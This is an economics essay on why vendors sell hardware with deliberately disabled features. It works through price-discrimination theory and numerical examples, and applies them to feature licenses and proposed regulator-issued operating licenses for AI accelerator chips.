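# Why vendors ship hardware with dormant capacity: the economics of versioning and its bearing on AI chip licensing

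## What does it mean to sell hardware that is partly switched off?

Manufacturers sometimes sell products that contain working parts the buyer cannot use. Makers of printers, DVD players, software and computer chips have all done this, usually so they can sell one design at two prices, a high price with everything working and a lower price with something disabled. Some proposals for regulating AI hardware now include a related technique, in which a chip checks for a digital key before it will run.

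*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) begins with two DVD players made by Sharp. The more expensive DVE611 could play discs in PAL, the European television format, on an American television. The cheaper DV740U could too, but Sharp gave its remote control a different plastic cover that hid the button for doing so. Owners who discovered this cut a hole in the plastic to use the feature.

Sharp kept the savings of large-scale manufacture by making much the same player for everybody. The cover then divided customers by their willingness to pay, meaning the most each would pay for the product. An American who seldom travels has little use for European discs, so loses almost nothing because of the cover. A wealthier customer who travels often may want those discs, and would probably pay more for a player anyway. McAfee calls this a reasonable hypothesis and gives no sales figures for it, but it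 explains why a company would bother to hide a button.

### Charging different buyers different prices

Sharp's motive depends on a gap between customers' willingness to pay and marginal cost, the cost to the seller of one more unit. (When an input is scarce, marginal cost includes the profit lost by not using it for something else.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that each additional player costs $60 to make, and that one customer would pay $200 and another $100. At a price of $200, the company sells one player and earns $140. At $100, it sells two and earns $80. If it could charge each customer a separate price, it would earn $180, and both would have a player.

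Economists call this price discrimination, which loosely means selling units of similar cost at different prices according to what buyers will pay. A precise definition has to account for differences in cost. Varian (1987) points out in the survey *Price Discrimination* that a seller may charge a distant customer more simply because delivery costs more, and that charging near and distant customers the same price can itself be discriminatory. Varian prefers the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when similar goods sell at prices in different ratios to their marginal costs. Stigler's example was a book priced at $15 in hardback and $5 in paperback, a larger difference than the binding could explain.

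According to the same survey, a seller needs three things to make this work. It must have enough market power to keep its price above marginal cost without losing its customers to a rival. It must be able to sort buyers, and it must stop those who buy cheaply from reselling to those who would have paid more. The hole in the plastic cover hurts the seller much as resale does, because a customer who upgrades the cheap player at home has no reason to buy the expensive one.

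The traditional classification of price discrimination, which the economist Arthur Pigou set out in 1920, has three kinds:

- First-degree discrimination charges the most that anyone would pay for each separate unit. It is rare, because sellers seldom know that much about their customers.
- Second-degree discrimination offers everyone the same schedule of prices, but the price depends on how much the customer buys. Quantity discounts are the standard case.
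- Third-degree discrimination charges different groups different prices, as with student discounts.

Sharp could not tell frequent travellers from other customers at the shop counter, so it could not set prices by group. It could instead offer everyone the same two players and let their choices reveal which kind of buyer they were. Economists usually call this second-degree price discrimination, extending Pigou's idea of pricing by quantity to include quality. Singh (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, for instance, treats product differentiation as something that is often part of quantity-based pricing.

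This practice is called versioning. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) describes a seller who knows that some buyers are eager and others reluctant, but can't tell which are which. The seller therefore offers several qualities of a product so that buyers sort themselves. Eager buyers may still choose the cheap version. The seller can discourage this by cutting the price of the good version, but Varian shows that it can do better by also making the cheap version worse, up to the point where the revenue it loses from reluctant buyers equals the extra it can charge eager ones.

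*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gave the name "damaged good" to a version that the seller deliberately makes worse, without saving any cost, in order to sell it cheaply without drawing away buyers of the full version. Some economists call such products "crimped". The usual textbook example is IBM's LaserPrinter E, which Varian describes as identical to the standard model except that it contained a chip that made it wait, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. A 2017 University of Groningen column, also titled *Damaged goods*, calls the printer a classic case of second-degree price discrimination. The practice is much older than electronics. Varian quotes Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French economist, on railways that left third-class carriages without roofs. Dupuit wrote that the company hit the poor "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich".

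It matters to the definition that the worse version is no cheaper to make, because otherwise its lower price might only reflect its lower cost. McAfee argues that when both versions cost the same to make, a competitive market would offer only the good one, because some rival would sell it at the damaged version's price. So charging less for a worse version that has no cost advantage is price discrimination. Whether it is profitable depends on how differently the two groups of buyers value what the seller has removed.

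Services can be damaged goods too. McAfee had heard from consultants that FedEx held back second-day packages so that customers would not count on early delivery. In March 2006, McAfee tested this by sending next-day and second-day packages from Pasadena to four destinations. According to FedEx's records, three of the second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then made the trip in one day.

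Unlike a late package, the Sharp player and the IBM printer give the customer something to unlock. Both contain dormant capacity, which is working hardware that the buyer receives but cannot use.

### Defective, cut, locked or licensed

It is hard to tell whether a chip has dormant capacity, because a broken circuit and a disabled one look the same to the owner. For example, Intel's 486SX processor, the 1991 economy version of the 486DX, lacked a working floating-point unit, the circuit that handles arithmetic with fractional numbers. Historians of computing disagree about why the unit didn't work.

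According to the familiar account, given by the IT History Society, all early 486SX chips were 486DX chips with a defective floating-point unit. If the rest of the processor passed its tests, Intel cut the unit's power and data connections with a laser and sold the chip for less. Molecular Expressions' *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, a university web page, also describes the first SX chips as discounted rejects and adds that Intel soon gave the SX its own design. Chipmakers sort finished chips by tested quality and sell them as different products, a practice called binning. On this account, the early SX had no dormant capacity, because the disabled unit had never worked, and Intel was selling chips it might otherwise have thrown away.

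The OS/2 Museum, a computer-history site, favours a different explanation, which comes from someone who claimed in a Wikipedia discussion to have worked on the 486 at Intel. By that account, the 486DX always had a mechanism for permanently disabling the floating-point unit after production, and Intel made the SX by using it, without testing the unit first. The site concedes that nobody can officially confirm this, but the dates support it. The DX began shipping in volume in late 1989 and the SX appeared only in mid-1991. For roughly the first 18 months, when chips with faulty floating-point units should have been most common, Intel therefore had no SX to sell them as. This is strong evidence that the SX did not begin as a way to sell rejects, though some rejects may still have been sold as SXs.

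If the second account is right, the typical 486SX was **a working chip with a permanent cut**, meaning that Intel disabled the floating-point unit at the factory and nobody could restore it. Some buyers had dormant capacity and others had a defective unit, and Intel would not have known which was in any particular SX.

A **working chip with a license lock** arrives with a feature switched off, and a signed digital license can switch it on. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that the chip can check, so customers cannot write their own licenses. Intel sold such locks under the name On Demand on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a one-time activation, either at manufacture or after purchase, or pay for metered use. The features included circuits that speed up jobs such as moving data or balancing network traffic.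 Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* explains how an administrator activates the features on a Lenovo server by downloading an activation key, uploading it through the server's management software, and turning the power off and on again.

A feature license is a license that a vendor sells to unlock dormant capacity. Intel's On Demand program, which sold such licenses, seems to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports no trace of the program on the newer Xeon 6.

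All of these chips run even with part of their capacity switched off. The remaining type is **a chip that needs a license to run at all**, which has been proposed for AI accelerators, the data-center chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

### Three things called a license

A governance license is a digital authorization, approved by a regulator, without which an AI chip stops working or works only in part. Each license covers a limited amount of use, after which the chip's owner needs another. The regulator can therefore stop a chip by withholding the next license, without sending the chip a command.

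One name for this idea is offline licensing, which Petrie (2024) uses in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Petrie's example is a small file that permits one particular chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. At a billion ticks a second, the license lasts a little under twelve days. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow for a milder version, in which a chip with an expired license continues at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets the allowance in arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles and notes that the license could arrive on physical media, so the chip would not need a network connection.

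*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, prefers the term "operating license" and compares it to the product key that unlocks software. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator issue the key. An operating license is a governance license only if the key depends on a regulator's approval, so a manufacturer that switches off its customers' chips for its own reasons is not enforcing one.

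The word "license" already had a settled meaning in the chip trade. The University of South Florida's *Export Controls* page defines an export license as the approval documentation by which an export agency authorizes a shipment or some other regulated activity. This kind of license is a legal document and does not affect how the chip works.

| | Feature license | Governance license | Export license |
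|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The vendor | A regulator | A government export agency |
| What the holder needs | To pay | To keep the regulator's approval | To get approval for the shipment |
| What checks it | The chip | The chip | Officials and the exporter |
| What happens without it | The chip runs without the extra feature | The chip stops or slows down | The export is illegal, but the chip runs normally |

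O'Gara and colleagues stress that the license a chip reads is unrelated to export approval, but a government could link the two. CNAS suggests doing so for shipments to countries where smuggling is likely. The export license would allow the chips to leave, and an operating license linked to its terms would determine whether they kept working after arrival.

Location tracking can show the authorities where a chip is, but it does not control whether the chip runs. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was still negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill, is meant to catch smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals among the methods the act would allow. The committee text that Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip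 Security Act* (2026) calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

The most important distinction is between the two kinds of license that a chip reads. A feature license adds something when the buyer pays, so a customer who never buys one still has the processor as sold. A governance license withholds operation when approval lapses, which may leave the owner with an accelerator that computes nothing. This difference remains even when a feature license involves recurring charges. Intel's metered plan required continuing payments, but customers were paying for extra features on a processor that already worked.

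Commercial and governance licenses are built similarly enough that advocates of governance licenses cite commercial ones as a precedent. CNAS observes that some businesses already use hardware operating licenses, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a deployed example. Commercial licensing might pay for governance licensing, because a chipmaker that wants to sell feature licenses has to build secure locks anyway, and a regulator could use them too. It might also make governance licensing normal, if buyers who are used to chips that need a key mind less when a regulator controls it. Or the two might conflict, because a vendor makes its money by switching hardware on and a regulator must be able to keep it off. More than one of these could be true at once, since a lock can be cheap to share even if the chipmaker and the regulator disagree about who decides when it opens.

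## When does it pay to sell a deliberately worse version?

Feature licenses can help pay for governance licenses only if locking chips is profitable, and often it isn't. A locked chip brings in customers who would never pay full price, but it also appeals to some who would, so the seller has to discount the unlocked chip to keep them buying it. Selling both versions is profitable when the seller earns more from the new customers than it loses on those discounts.

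### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip costs $100 to make and that the chipmaker can lock some of its features at no extra cost. There are 100 high-value buyers, who would each pay up to $1,000 for the full chip or $500 for the locked one, and 150 low-value buyers, who would each pay up to $400 for the full chip or $350 for the locked one. Each buyer wants one chip, and the chipmaker cannot tell the two groups apart.

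If the chipmaker sells only the full chip, it has two sensible prices. At $1,000 it sells only to the high-value buyers and earns $900 on each, or $90,000 in total. At $400 it sells to everyone and earns $300 on each, or $75,000 in total. So it charges $1,000, and the low-value buyers don't buy a chip.

Now the chipmaker adds a locked chip at $350, the most that low-value buyers will pay. It can no longer charge $1,000 for the full chip, because high-value buyers would get nothing out of paying $1,000 for something worth exactly that to them. The locked chip would leave them $150 better off, since it is worth $500 to them and costs $350. To keep these buyers, the chipmaker has to set a price p for the full chip that leaves them at least as well off:

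1,000 − p ≥ 500 − 350

The highest price that satisfies this inequality is $850. High-value buyers are indifferent between the two versions at that price, so a cautious seller would charge a dollar less. Economists call the inequality a self-selection constraint because it makes buyers choose the version the seller meant for them. Low-value buyers have no reason to switch to the full chip, which is worth only $400 to them.

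| What the chipmaker sells | Price | Buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip only | $1,000 | 100 high-value | $90,000 |
| Full chip only | $400 | All 250 | $75,000 |
| Locked chip only | $350 | All 250 | $62,500 |
| Both | $850 full, $350 locked | 100 full, 150 locked | $112,500 |

McAfee (2006), in *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, shows that the same two limits set the prices in any market with two such types of buyer. Low-value buyers pay everything the worse version is worth to them. High-value buyers pay as much as the seller can charge without making them switch to the worse version, so they usually pay less than the better version is worth to them.

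With two groups of buyers, adding a locked version pays if the total margin on new buyers exceeds the total discount given to existing ones. Here the chipmaker earns $250 on each of 150 new buyers, or $37,500, and gives up $150 on each of 100 existing buyers, or $15,000, so its profit rises by $22,500.

The lock pays only if there are between 60 and 900 low-value buyers. With fewer, the chipmaker would lose more from the discount than it gained from the new sales. With more, it would earn more by selling everyone the full chip at $400, because the extra $50 from each low-value buyer would add up to more than the $450 lost on each high-value buyer.

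### When the lock hurts everyone equally

The lock in this example removes half of the chip's value for high-value buyers but only an eighth for low-value buyers. Suppose instead that the locked chip is worth 80 percent of the full one to everyone, or $800 to high-value buyers and $320 to low-value buyers.

The chipmaker can sell the locked chip for $320. But a high-value buyer would then gain $480 by choosing it, so the chipmaker can charge no more than $520 for the full chip. The two versions together earn $75,000, with $33,000 from low-value buyers and $42,000 from high-value buyers. Selling only the full chip at $1,000 would earn $15,000 more, so the chipmaker offers only that version.

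A more severe lock would not help. If the locked chip were worth 50 percent of the full one to everyone, the two versions would still earn $75,000. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) explains why by comparing a worse version to a random price. With the 80 percent lock, each buyer pays what they would pay on average if the chipmaker charged $400 for the full chip 80 percent of the time and $1,000 the other 20 percent. That average is $320 for a low-value buyer (80 percent of $400) and $520 for a high-value buyer (80 percent of $400 plus 20 percent of $1,000).

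A mixture of two prices cannot bring in more revenue than the better of the two. In this example both prices bring in $100,000, so every mixture does too. But a mixture is less profitable than charging $1,000 because the chipmaker has to make 250 chips instead of 100.

A lock that lowers the chip's value by the same dollar amount for every buyer is even less profitable. If it removes $50 of value, the locked chip is worth $950 to high-value buyers and $350 to low-value buyers. The chipmaker can then charge only $400 for the full chip, and profit falls to $67,500. The chipmaker needs a lock that removes a much larger share of the full chip's value for high-value buyers than for low-value buyers.

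### From product lines to damaged goods

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gave the first formal model of how a monopolist should design a range of qualities for buyers it cannot tell apart. In the model, each buyer takes one unit and places a fixed value on each unit of quality, but that value differs between buyers. Each improvement in quality adds more to the production cost than the last.

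Suppose a product of quality q costs q²/2 to make, and half of buyers would pay $3 for each unit of quality while the other half would pay $4. Competing companies would offer qualities 3 and 4, where the cost of slightly more quality equals its value to the buyer. A monopolist would offer 2 and 4. Cutting the cheaper product's quality slightly below 3 loses almost no profit on the people who buy it, because the last bit of quality was worth barely more than it cost. But each unit of quality removed lets the monopolist charge $1 more for the better product, because the cheaper one becomes less tempting to the $4 buyers. The monopolist stops at 2 because a further cut would lose more on the $3 buyers than it gained on the $4 buyers. If there were at least three $4 buyers for every $3 buyer, the monopolist would not serve the $3 buyers.

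This explains why a company might make its cheap product worse than it needs to be, but not why it would make a good product and then disable part of it. In Mussa and Rosen's model, the cheap product costs less to make, and Lahr and colleagues point out that even a competitive market would offer a range of qualities. If the buyers stay the same but both versions cost the same to make, the model becomes the 80 percent case, and the monopolist sells one version.

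In their 1996 paper, Deneckere and McAfee dropped the assumption that everyone values the worse version at the same fraction of the better one. They let that fraction vary with how much the buyer would pay for the full product, and found that damaging goods could then be profitable, even when the damage itself cost money, as with the extra chip in IBM's slow printer. In the worked example, the chipmaker could spend up to $150 on locking each cheap chip and still earn at least as much as it would by selling only full ones.

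Deneckere and McAfee gave a condition under which selling a damaged version is profitable, but it depended on how many buyers valued the product at each level, which a seller seldom knows in detail. McAfee's 2007 paper gave a condition that does not require this information.

### McAfee's condition

Let v be the most that a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(v) the most that the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. McAfee proved that selling both is profitable if this ratio falls as v rises, near the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone:

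(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

The seller should offer only the full product if the ratio never falls across buyers who value the damaged product at more than its cost.

The ratio is the most the seller could earn on a damaged unit divided by the most it could earn on a full one. In the worked example, it falls from 250/300, or 83 percent, for low-value buyers to 400/900, or 44 percent, for high-value buyers, so selling two versions pays. If the locked chip is instead worth 80 percent of the full one to every buyer, the ratio rises from 220/300, or 73 percent, to 700/900, or 78 percent, and selling two versions does not pay. Whenever the damaged version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every buyer, the ratio stays flat if the product costs nothing to make and rises if it costs anything, so it never favours a second version.

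It may seem odd that the number of buyers at each value drops out, since the two-group rule depends on exactly that. The proof starts from the same comparison. Suppose the seller charges the best single price, p, for the full product, and then offers the damaged version to people who value the full product at just under p. If it reaches down by one dollar of value, it earns λ(p) − c on each new buyer. It must also cut the price of the full product for every existing buyer, by the amount λ′(p), which is how much the value of the damaged version changes when v changes by a dollar. So the seller gains if

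(new buyers) × (λ(p) − c) > (existing buyers) × λ′(p)

The number of existing buyers for each new one follows from the seller's original choice of price. If p was the best price, then cutting the price of the full product by a dollar would just break even, with the dollar lost on each existing buyer offset by the p − c gained on each new one. So there are p − c existing buyers for each new buyer. Substituting this into the inequality gives λ(p) − c > λ′(p)(p − c), which is true exactly when the ratio is falling at p.

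McAfee's proof needs buyers at every level of value, so that some are always just below the best price. My two-group example has no buyers between $400 and $1,000, which is why it also needs at least 60 low-value buyers. Even with a continuous range, the distribution affects how much the seller gains. It also affects the best single price, and therefore where the seller should check the ratio.

### Setting the two prices

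McAfee describes the best pair of prices using marginal revenue, which is the extra revenue from one more sale after subtracting the price cut that everyone else receives. Two conditions must hold:

- The seller should keep selling the damaged version until its marginal revenue falls to the cost of making it. The last buyer is the same one at whom a company selling only damaged products would stop.
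- The dividing line between the two versions should fall where the marginal revenue from the full product equals the marginal revenue from the damaged one. Cost does not affect this line, because moving a buyer from one version to the other saves the seller nothing.

For example, imagine 1,000 buyers whose values for a full chip range evenly from $0 to $1,000. A buyer who values the full chip at v dollars values the locked one at λ(v) = v − v²/2,000, which is $180 for a $200 buyer and $500 for a $1,000 buyer. Each chip costs $100 to make. With one version, the chipmaker charges $550, sells 450 chips and earns $202,500. With two versions, it sells 333 full chips at about $589 and 183 locked chips at about $367, and earns roughly $211,800.

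The dividing line between buyers of the full chip and buyers of the locked version falls at those who value the full chip at $667. If the cost of a chip doubles to $200, that line doesn't move, but both prices rise and the chipmaker stops selling the locked version to the buyers who value it least. Once a chip costs more than about $333, the locked version isn't worth selling to anyone, which is one reason shortages matter for AI chips.

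The lock raises profit by less than 5 percent in this example, compared with 25 percent in the two-group example, because buyers here do not fall into two distinct groups. Many of those who choose the locked chip would have bought the full one at $550.

### The ideal damaged version

The most profitable lock would not reduce the chip's value to low-value buyers, and would leave it worth no more to high-value buyers than to low-value ones. In the two-group example, the locked chip would be worth $400 to everybody. The chipmaker could sell it for $400 and still charge $1,000 for the full chip, since no high-value buyer would gain by switching. It would earn $135,000, the same as if it could charge each buyer the most they would pay. With the original lock, it earns $22,500 less, partly because the lock removes $50 of value for each low-value buyer and partly because each high-value buyer could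 gain $150 by buying the locked chip instead.

McAfee describes the ideal worse version as one that keeps the basic functionality but leaves out the high-value services. Airlines come close to this when they require passengers with cheap tickets to stay over a Saturday night. Holidaymakers are often away for the weekend anyway, but business travellers want to be at home. Windows XP Home is also a close match, because it lacked features such as remote desktop that were mainly useful to companies.

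McAfee conceded that the theory was not much help in explaining Microsoft Office 2003. The standard edition included PowerPoint and Excel, which McAfee thought home users needed less, and left out Publisher, which they might have wanted for school announcements. These cases rely on guesses about who wants which feature, not on data about what customers would pay, so they illustrate the theory without really testing it.

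They do suggest that it matters what a chipmaker locks. Slowing a whole chip by a fifth may be close to the 80 percent case, if every customer's work slows in the same proportion. Switching off a circuit that only some customers use is more promising, if those customers would also pay more for the chip. Even a general slowdown can work if low-value buyers don't need the speed, as IBM presumably reasoned about people who printed a few pages at a time.

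### A more general test

Anderson and Dana's *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (2009) extends the result to many other kinds of price discrimination. It shows that offering several versions is profitable if and only if upgrading a product raises surplus by a larger percentage for buyers who are willing to pay more. Surplus is what a buyer would pay for the product minus what it costs the seller.

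In the worked example, unlocking the chip raises surplus by 125 percent for a high-value buyer, from $400 to $900, and by 20 percent for a low-value buyer, from $250 to $300. If the locked chip is worth 80 percent of the full one, the increase is smaller for high-value buyers (29 percent) than for low-value buyers (36 percent), so the seller should offer one version.

For damaged goods, this is McAfee's test in inverted form. It also works when the versions cost different amounts, and it covers coupons, discounts for buying early and products that get cheaper over time. A coupon, for instance, is a damaged version of a discount because the customer has to spend time finding it.

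The test also helps explain why many companies sell only one version, unlike the monopolist in Mussa and Rosen's model, which sells a line of products. In a 2005 draft of the same paper, Anderson and Dana argue that the difference is a limit on quality. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist can always improve its best product, and does so until the next improvement would cost as much as its keenest customers would pay for it. The resulting product is too expensive to make for everybody. A real company often has one design that it can't improve quickly but can easily make worse. If the best available version is cheap enough to make, the company may do best by selling it to everyone it serves. A chipmaker with a finished design is in this position.

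### What the theory assumes

These results all assume that the seller has market power. In the worked example, suppose a rival starts selling an equivalent full chip for $390. The chipmaker now has to match that price to keep high-value buyers, and low-value buyers will pay it too. Low-value buyers would take a locked chip only at $50 less, although it costs just as much to make, so the chipmaker would do better to unlock every chip. The lock is useful only while rivals' prices let the chipmaker charge more for a full chip than low-value buyers would pay.

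Mussa and Rosen assume that the seller cannot prevent resale, and versioning still works because anyone can already buy the cheap version. Reselling a locked chip does no harm unless someone unlocks it.

Suppose buyers can unlock the $350 chip themselves, or pay someone else to do it, for $100. No one would pay more than $450 for a full chip, and the chipmaker's profit would fall to $72,500. It would do better to withdraw the locked version and go back to earning $90,000. In this example, a lock is worth having only if it costs a buyer at least $275 to break. McAfee describes an alteration that is harder to undo in his lecture notes. Brazil switched to ethanol as a motor fuel in the 1970s and mixed in a little gasoline so that people wouldn't drink it.

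The assumption that each buyer wants one unit is reasonable for DVD players but doubtful for data-center chips, which customers buy in large numbers. If two locked chips can do the work of one full chip, a high-value buyer could pay $700 for a pair and get $1,000 of value. The chipmaker would then have to cut the price of the full chip from $850 to $700, and the gain from versioning would shrink from $22,500 to $7,500. McAfee also notes that the prediction of higher total sales depends on the one-unit assumption.

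Finally, McAfee's model assumes that buyers differ in only one way, so what someone would pay for the full product determines what they would pay for the damaged one. Real buyers differ in more ways. One customer may need a lot of memory and another fast networking, even though both would pay the same for the full chip.

Versioning is more attractive when products have several attributes. Lahr and colleagues prove that with two or more attributes, the most profitable menu for almost any population of buyers contains infinitely many versions, provided that adding versions costs nothing. This holds even when buyers value each attribute in proportion to its quality, an assumption that rules out versioning when products differ in only one attribute. A seller with several features to remove can offer different cheap versions to different buyers, attracting new customers without making any one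 version too tempting to existing customers.

Real menus are shorter because each extra version costs money to design and market, and long menus confuse customers. Lahr and colleagues point to Amazon's cloud service EC2, which offered one type of virtual machine in 2006 and now lists more than 1,300 in a single region. That is consistent with their theory, but larger machines also use more hardware, so cost differences must explain some of the variety.

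Buyers may even disagree about which version is better. Tan (2026), in *Screening with Product Mismatch*, gives the example of cloud services, where experts want full control and beginners find it a nuisance. Removing features might then improve the product for some buyers, so the seller has to steer people towards versions that suit them imperfectly. Tan finds that if buyers with advanced needs will also pay more, the seller will sell its basic product to some people who should have a more advanced one, while pricing out others whom the basic product would suit better.

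### Finding out whether a feature is worth locking

To apply any of this, a company needs to know how much its customers value each version and how those two values are related. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to find out from sales figures.

A test that follows from earlier work by Ghili compares how many units of each version the seller would sell if it offered that version alone at its most profitable price. If it would sell more of the worse version, it should offer both and charge more for the better one. Otherwise it should sell only the better one. In the worked example, the chipmaker would sell 250 locked chips alone (at $350) but only 100 full chips (at $1,000), so it should offer both. When the locked chip is worth 80 percent as much as the full one, its most profitable price alone is $800, and the chipmaker would sell 100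 of either, so the locked version brings in no new buyers.

Ghili and colleagues split each buyer's value into a baseline, which is what the worse version is worth to them, and a premium for the upgrade. A feature is suitable for price discrimination if buyers with a higher baseline also have a higher premium. But if everyone agrees on which version is better, the premium must rise more than proportionally with the baseline. This amounts to Anderson and Dana's condition when production costs are zero.

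If buyers who value the basic version more would pay less extra for the feature, the feature is a poor way to identify those willing to pay the most. Ghili and colleagues cite research on news subscriptions which found that the readers most willing to pay tended to read less, so charging by the article would not collect more from them. If some buyers prefer the version that most people think is worse, the seller may want to charge more for it. For instance, an AI company could charge extra for a weaker but faster model if banks were its least price-sensitive customers and cared mostly about speed.

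A seller can learn about these values by running two kinds of price experiment:

- In a **total-market test**, it changes the price of both versions by the same amount. This gives existing customers no reason to switch between them. If a discount brings in people who lean towards the worse version more than existing customers do, then people with low baselines also tend to have low premiums, and the feature may be useful for price discrimination.
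- In a **partial-market test**, it changes the price of only one version. If many customers respond by switching versions instead of starting or stopping buying altogether, customers differ widely in their baselines, so there is something to gain from charging them different prices.

The researchers tried this with an unnamed Asian airline that charged passengers to choose their seats. The two versions were choosing a seat at least three days before departure and choosing one later, and the airline had always charged the same for both. The main analysis covered about 71,000 bookings made between 3 and 14 days before the flight. Some passengers saw the normal price, some saw 30 or 60 percent off for choosing early, and some saw one of those discounts whether they chose early or late.

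The partial-market tests suggested that passengers varied a lot in how much they would pay to choose a seat. About 18 percent of the extra early purchases came from people who would otherwise have bought late, compared with the 5 percent that the researchers would expect if willingness to pay did not vary. But the total-market tests suggested that timing was a poor way to separate these passengers. The ratio of late to early purchases showed no clear trend as the discount grew. It was 4.4 to 1 at the normal price, 4.0 to 1 with 30 percent off and 4.5 to 1 with 60 percent off.

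Ghili and colleagues then used the results to estimate a model of demand and find the best prices. With the normal price set at 100, these were 151.9 for early choice and 155.0 for late choice. Charging these separate prices would have raised revenue by less than a hundredth of a percent compared with charging everyone 154. According to the model, raising both prices from 100 to 154 would have increased revenue by about 10 percent, but that figure is an extrapolation because the experiment tested only discounts.

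The estimated relationship between baselines and premiums was close to zero but imprecise. A more detailed model that included the passenger's gender and whether the flight was at night gave a noticeably higher estimate. Even so, separate prices increased revenue by only 0.01 percent, so the conclusion that the airline had little to gain seems fairly secure.

The researchers also simulated a market much better suited to versioning, in which nearly everyone preferred the same version and people with high baselines would pay much more for it. The best policy was to charge about 20 percent more for the better version, which earned 4 percent more than charging the same price for both. They mention similar gains in other research on this kind of price discrimination and know of no study that reports much larger ones. For a chipmaker, a gain of that size would have to cover the cost of building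 the lock and keeping people from breaking it.

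## Do buyers gain or lose from locked versions?

A chipmaker locks chips to raise its own profit, but buyers can gain too. Whether they do depends mostly on what the chipmaker would sell if it couldn't lock anything. Varian points out that buyers at the cheaper end of the market might get nothing at all if sellers didn't deliberately reduce quality, though he accepts that the practice seems perverse.

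In the worked example, buyers can gain or lose from locking, depending on how many low-value buyers there are. Each chip costs $100 to make. High-value buyers would pay up to $1,000 for the full chip or $500 for the locked one, and low-value buyers would pay up to $400 for the full chip or $350 for the locked one. With 100 high-value and 150 low-value buyers, a chipmaker that can't lock chips charges $1,000 and sells only to the high-value group. With 400 low-value buyers instead of 150, it charges $400 and sells to everyone. If it can lock chips, it charges $850 for the full chip and $350 for the locked one in both markets, so high-value buyers pay $150 less in the first market and $450 more in the second.

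In the table, a buyer's gain is what the chip is worth to them minus the price, and total surplus is profit plus buyers' gains.

| | 150 low-value buyers, no lock | 150 low-value buyers, with lock | 400 low-value buyers, no lock | 400 low-value buyers, with lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $90,000 | $112,500 | $150,000 | $175,000 |
| High-value buyers' gain | $0 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
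| Low-value buyers' gain | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total surplus | $90,000 | $127,500 | $210,000 | $190,000 |

In the smaller market, the lock leads 150 people to buy a chip when they would otherwise have bought nothing. The chip is worth $350 to each of them and costs $100 to make, so these sales add $37,500 to total surplus. High-value buyers pay $850 instead of $1,000.

Without the lock, every buyer in the larger market would have had a full chip. The lock makes the chip worth $50 less to each of the 400 low-value buyers, so total surplus falls by $20,000. High-value buyers pay $850 for a full chip that would otherwise have cost them $400.

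When the lock is profitable, it raises total surplus if there are fewer than 200 low-value buyers and lowers it if there are more. The threshold is 200 because a chipmaker without a lock would start selling to everyone at that point.

In this example, low-value buyers neither gain nor lose from the lock, because the chipmaker always charges them exactly what their chip is worth to them. The lock affects only the chipmaker and the high-value buyers. The example therefore doesn't support the common defense of cheap versions, which is that they benefit customers who can't afford the full product.

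### When nobody loses

Deneckere and McAfee argued in 1996 that damaging a product can make someone better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. They added that the seller and every type of buyer may even gain.

Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, gives two conditions for a damaged version to be what he calls a weak Pareto improvement in a market with two types of buyer. Selling it must be profitable, and the seller must otherwise prefer to serve only the high-value group. The improvement is weak because low-value buyers only break even. If the seller would otherwise have served everyone, the damaged version lowers total surplus.

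High-value buyers gain in the smaller market only because the lock is imperfect. A perfect lock would leave the locked chip worth $400 to every buyer. Total surplus would rise to $135,000, but buyers would get none of it.

*Differential pricing and welfare* (Varian, 2018) describes an airline with 50 business travellers who would pay $500 and 50 tourists who would pay $200. If the airline requires a Saturday night stay for the cheap fare, and business travellers dislike that enough to keep paying $500, its revenue rises from $25,000 to $35,000 and no passenger gains anything. If business travellers would pay only $250 to avoid staying over, the airline has to cut the unrestricted fare to $440, and they gain $60 each.

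Varian notes that the conditions for a Pareto improvement are much stricter when there are many types of buyer. The earlier example, with 1,000 buyers whose values for a full chip range evenly from $0 to $1,000, does not meet them. Adding a locked version at $367 raises the price of the full chip from $550 to $589. About 120 buyers gain, including some who would otherwise have bought nothing, but nearly 400 lose. Total surplus falls slightly, from about $303,800 to $300,900.

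Lower production costs can also make everyone better off. *Price Discrimination and Patent Policy* (Hausman and MacKie-Mason, 1988) gives an example in which a company can build a small plant that makes each unit for $10, or pay a fixed $65 for a larger plant that makes each unit for $5. If it must charge everyone the same price, it builds the small plant and charges $42.97. If it can charge two groups of customers different prices, it sells enough to justify the larger plant, and charges them $21.67 and $6.25. Both groups were already buying, and both now pay less. Locked chips could have the same effect if the extra sales made every chip cheaper to produce, but not if the factories were already full.

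### Products that last

Chips last for years, so buyers can wait for prices to fall. In Hahn's main model, a seller that offers only the full product sells to high-value buyers first and then cuts the price to reach everyone else. High-value buyers expect this, so they won't pay as much at the start. With a damaged version, the seller can serve low-value buyers immediately and no longer has that reason to cut the price later.

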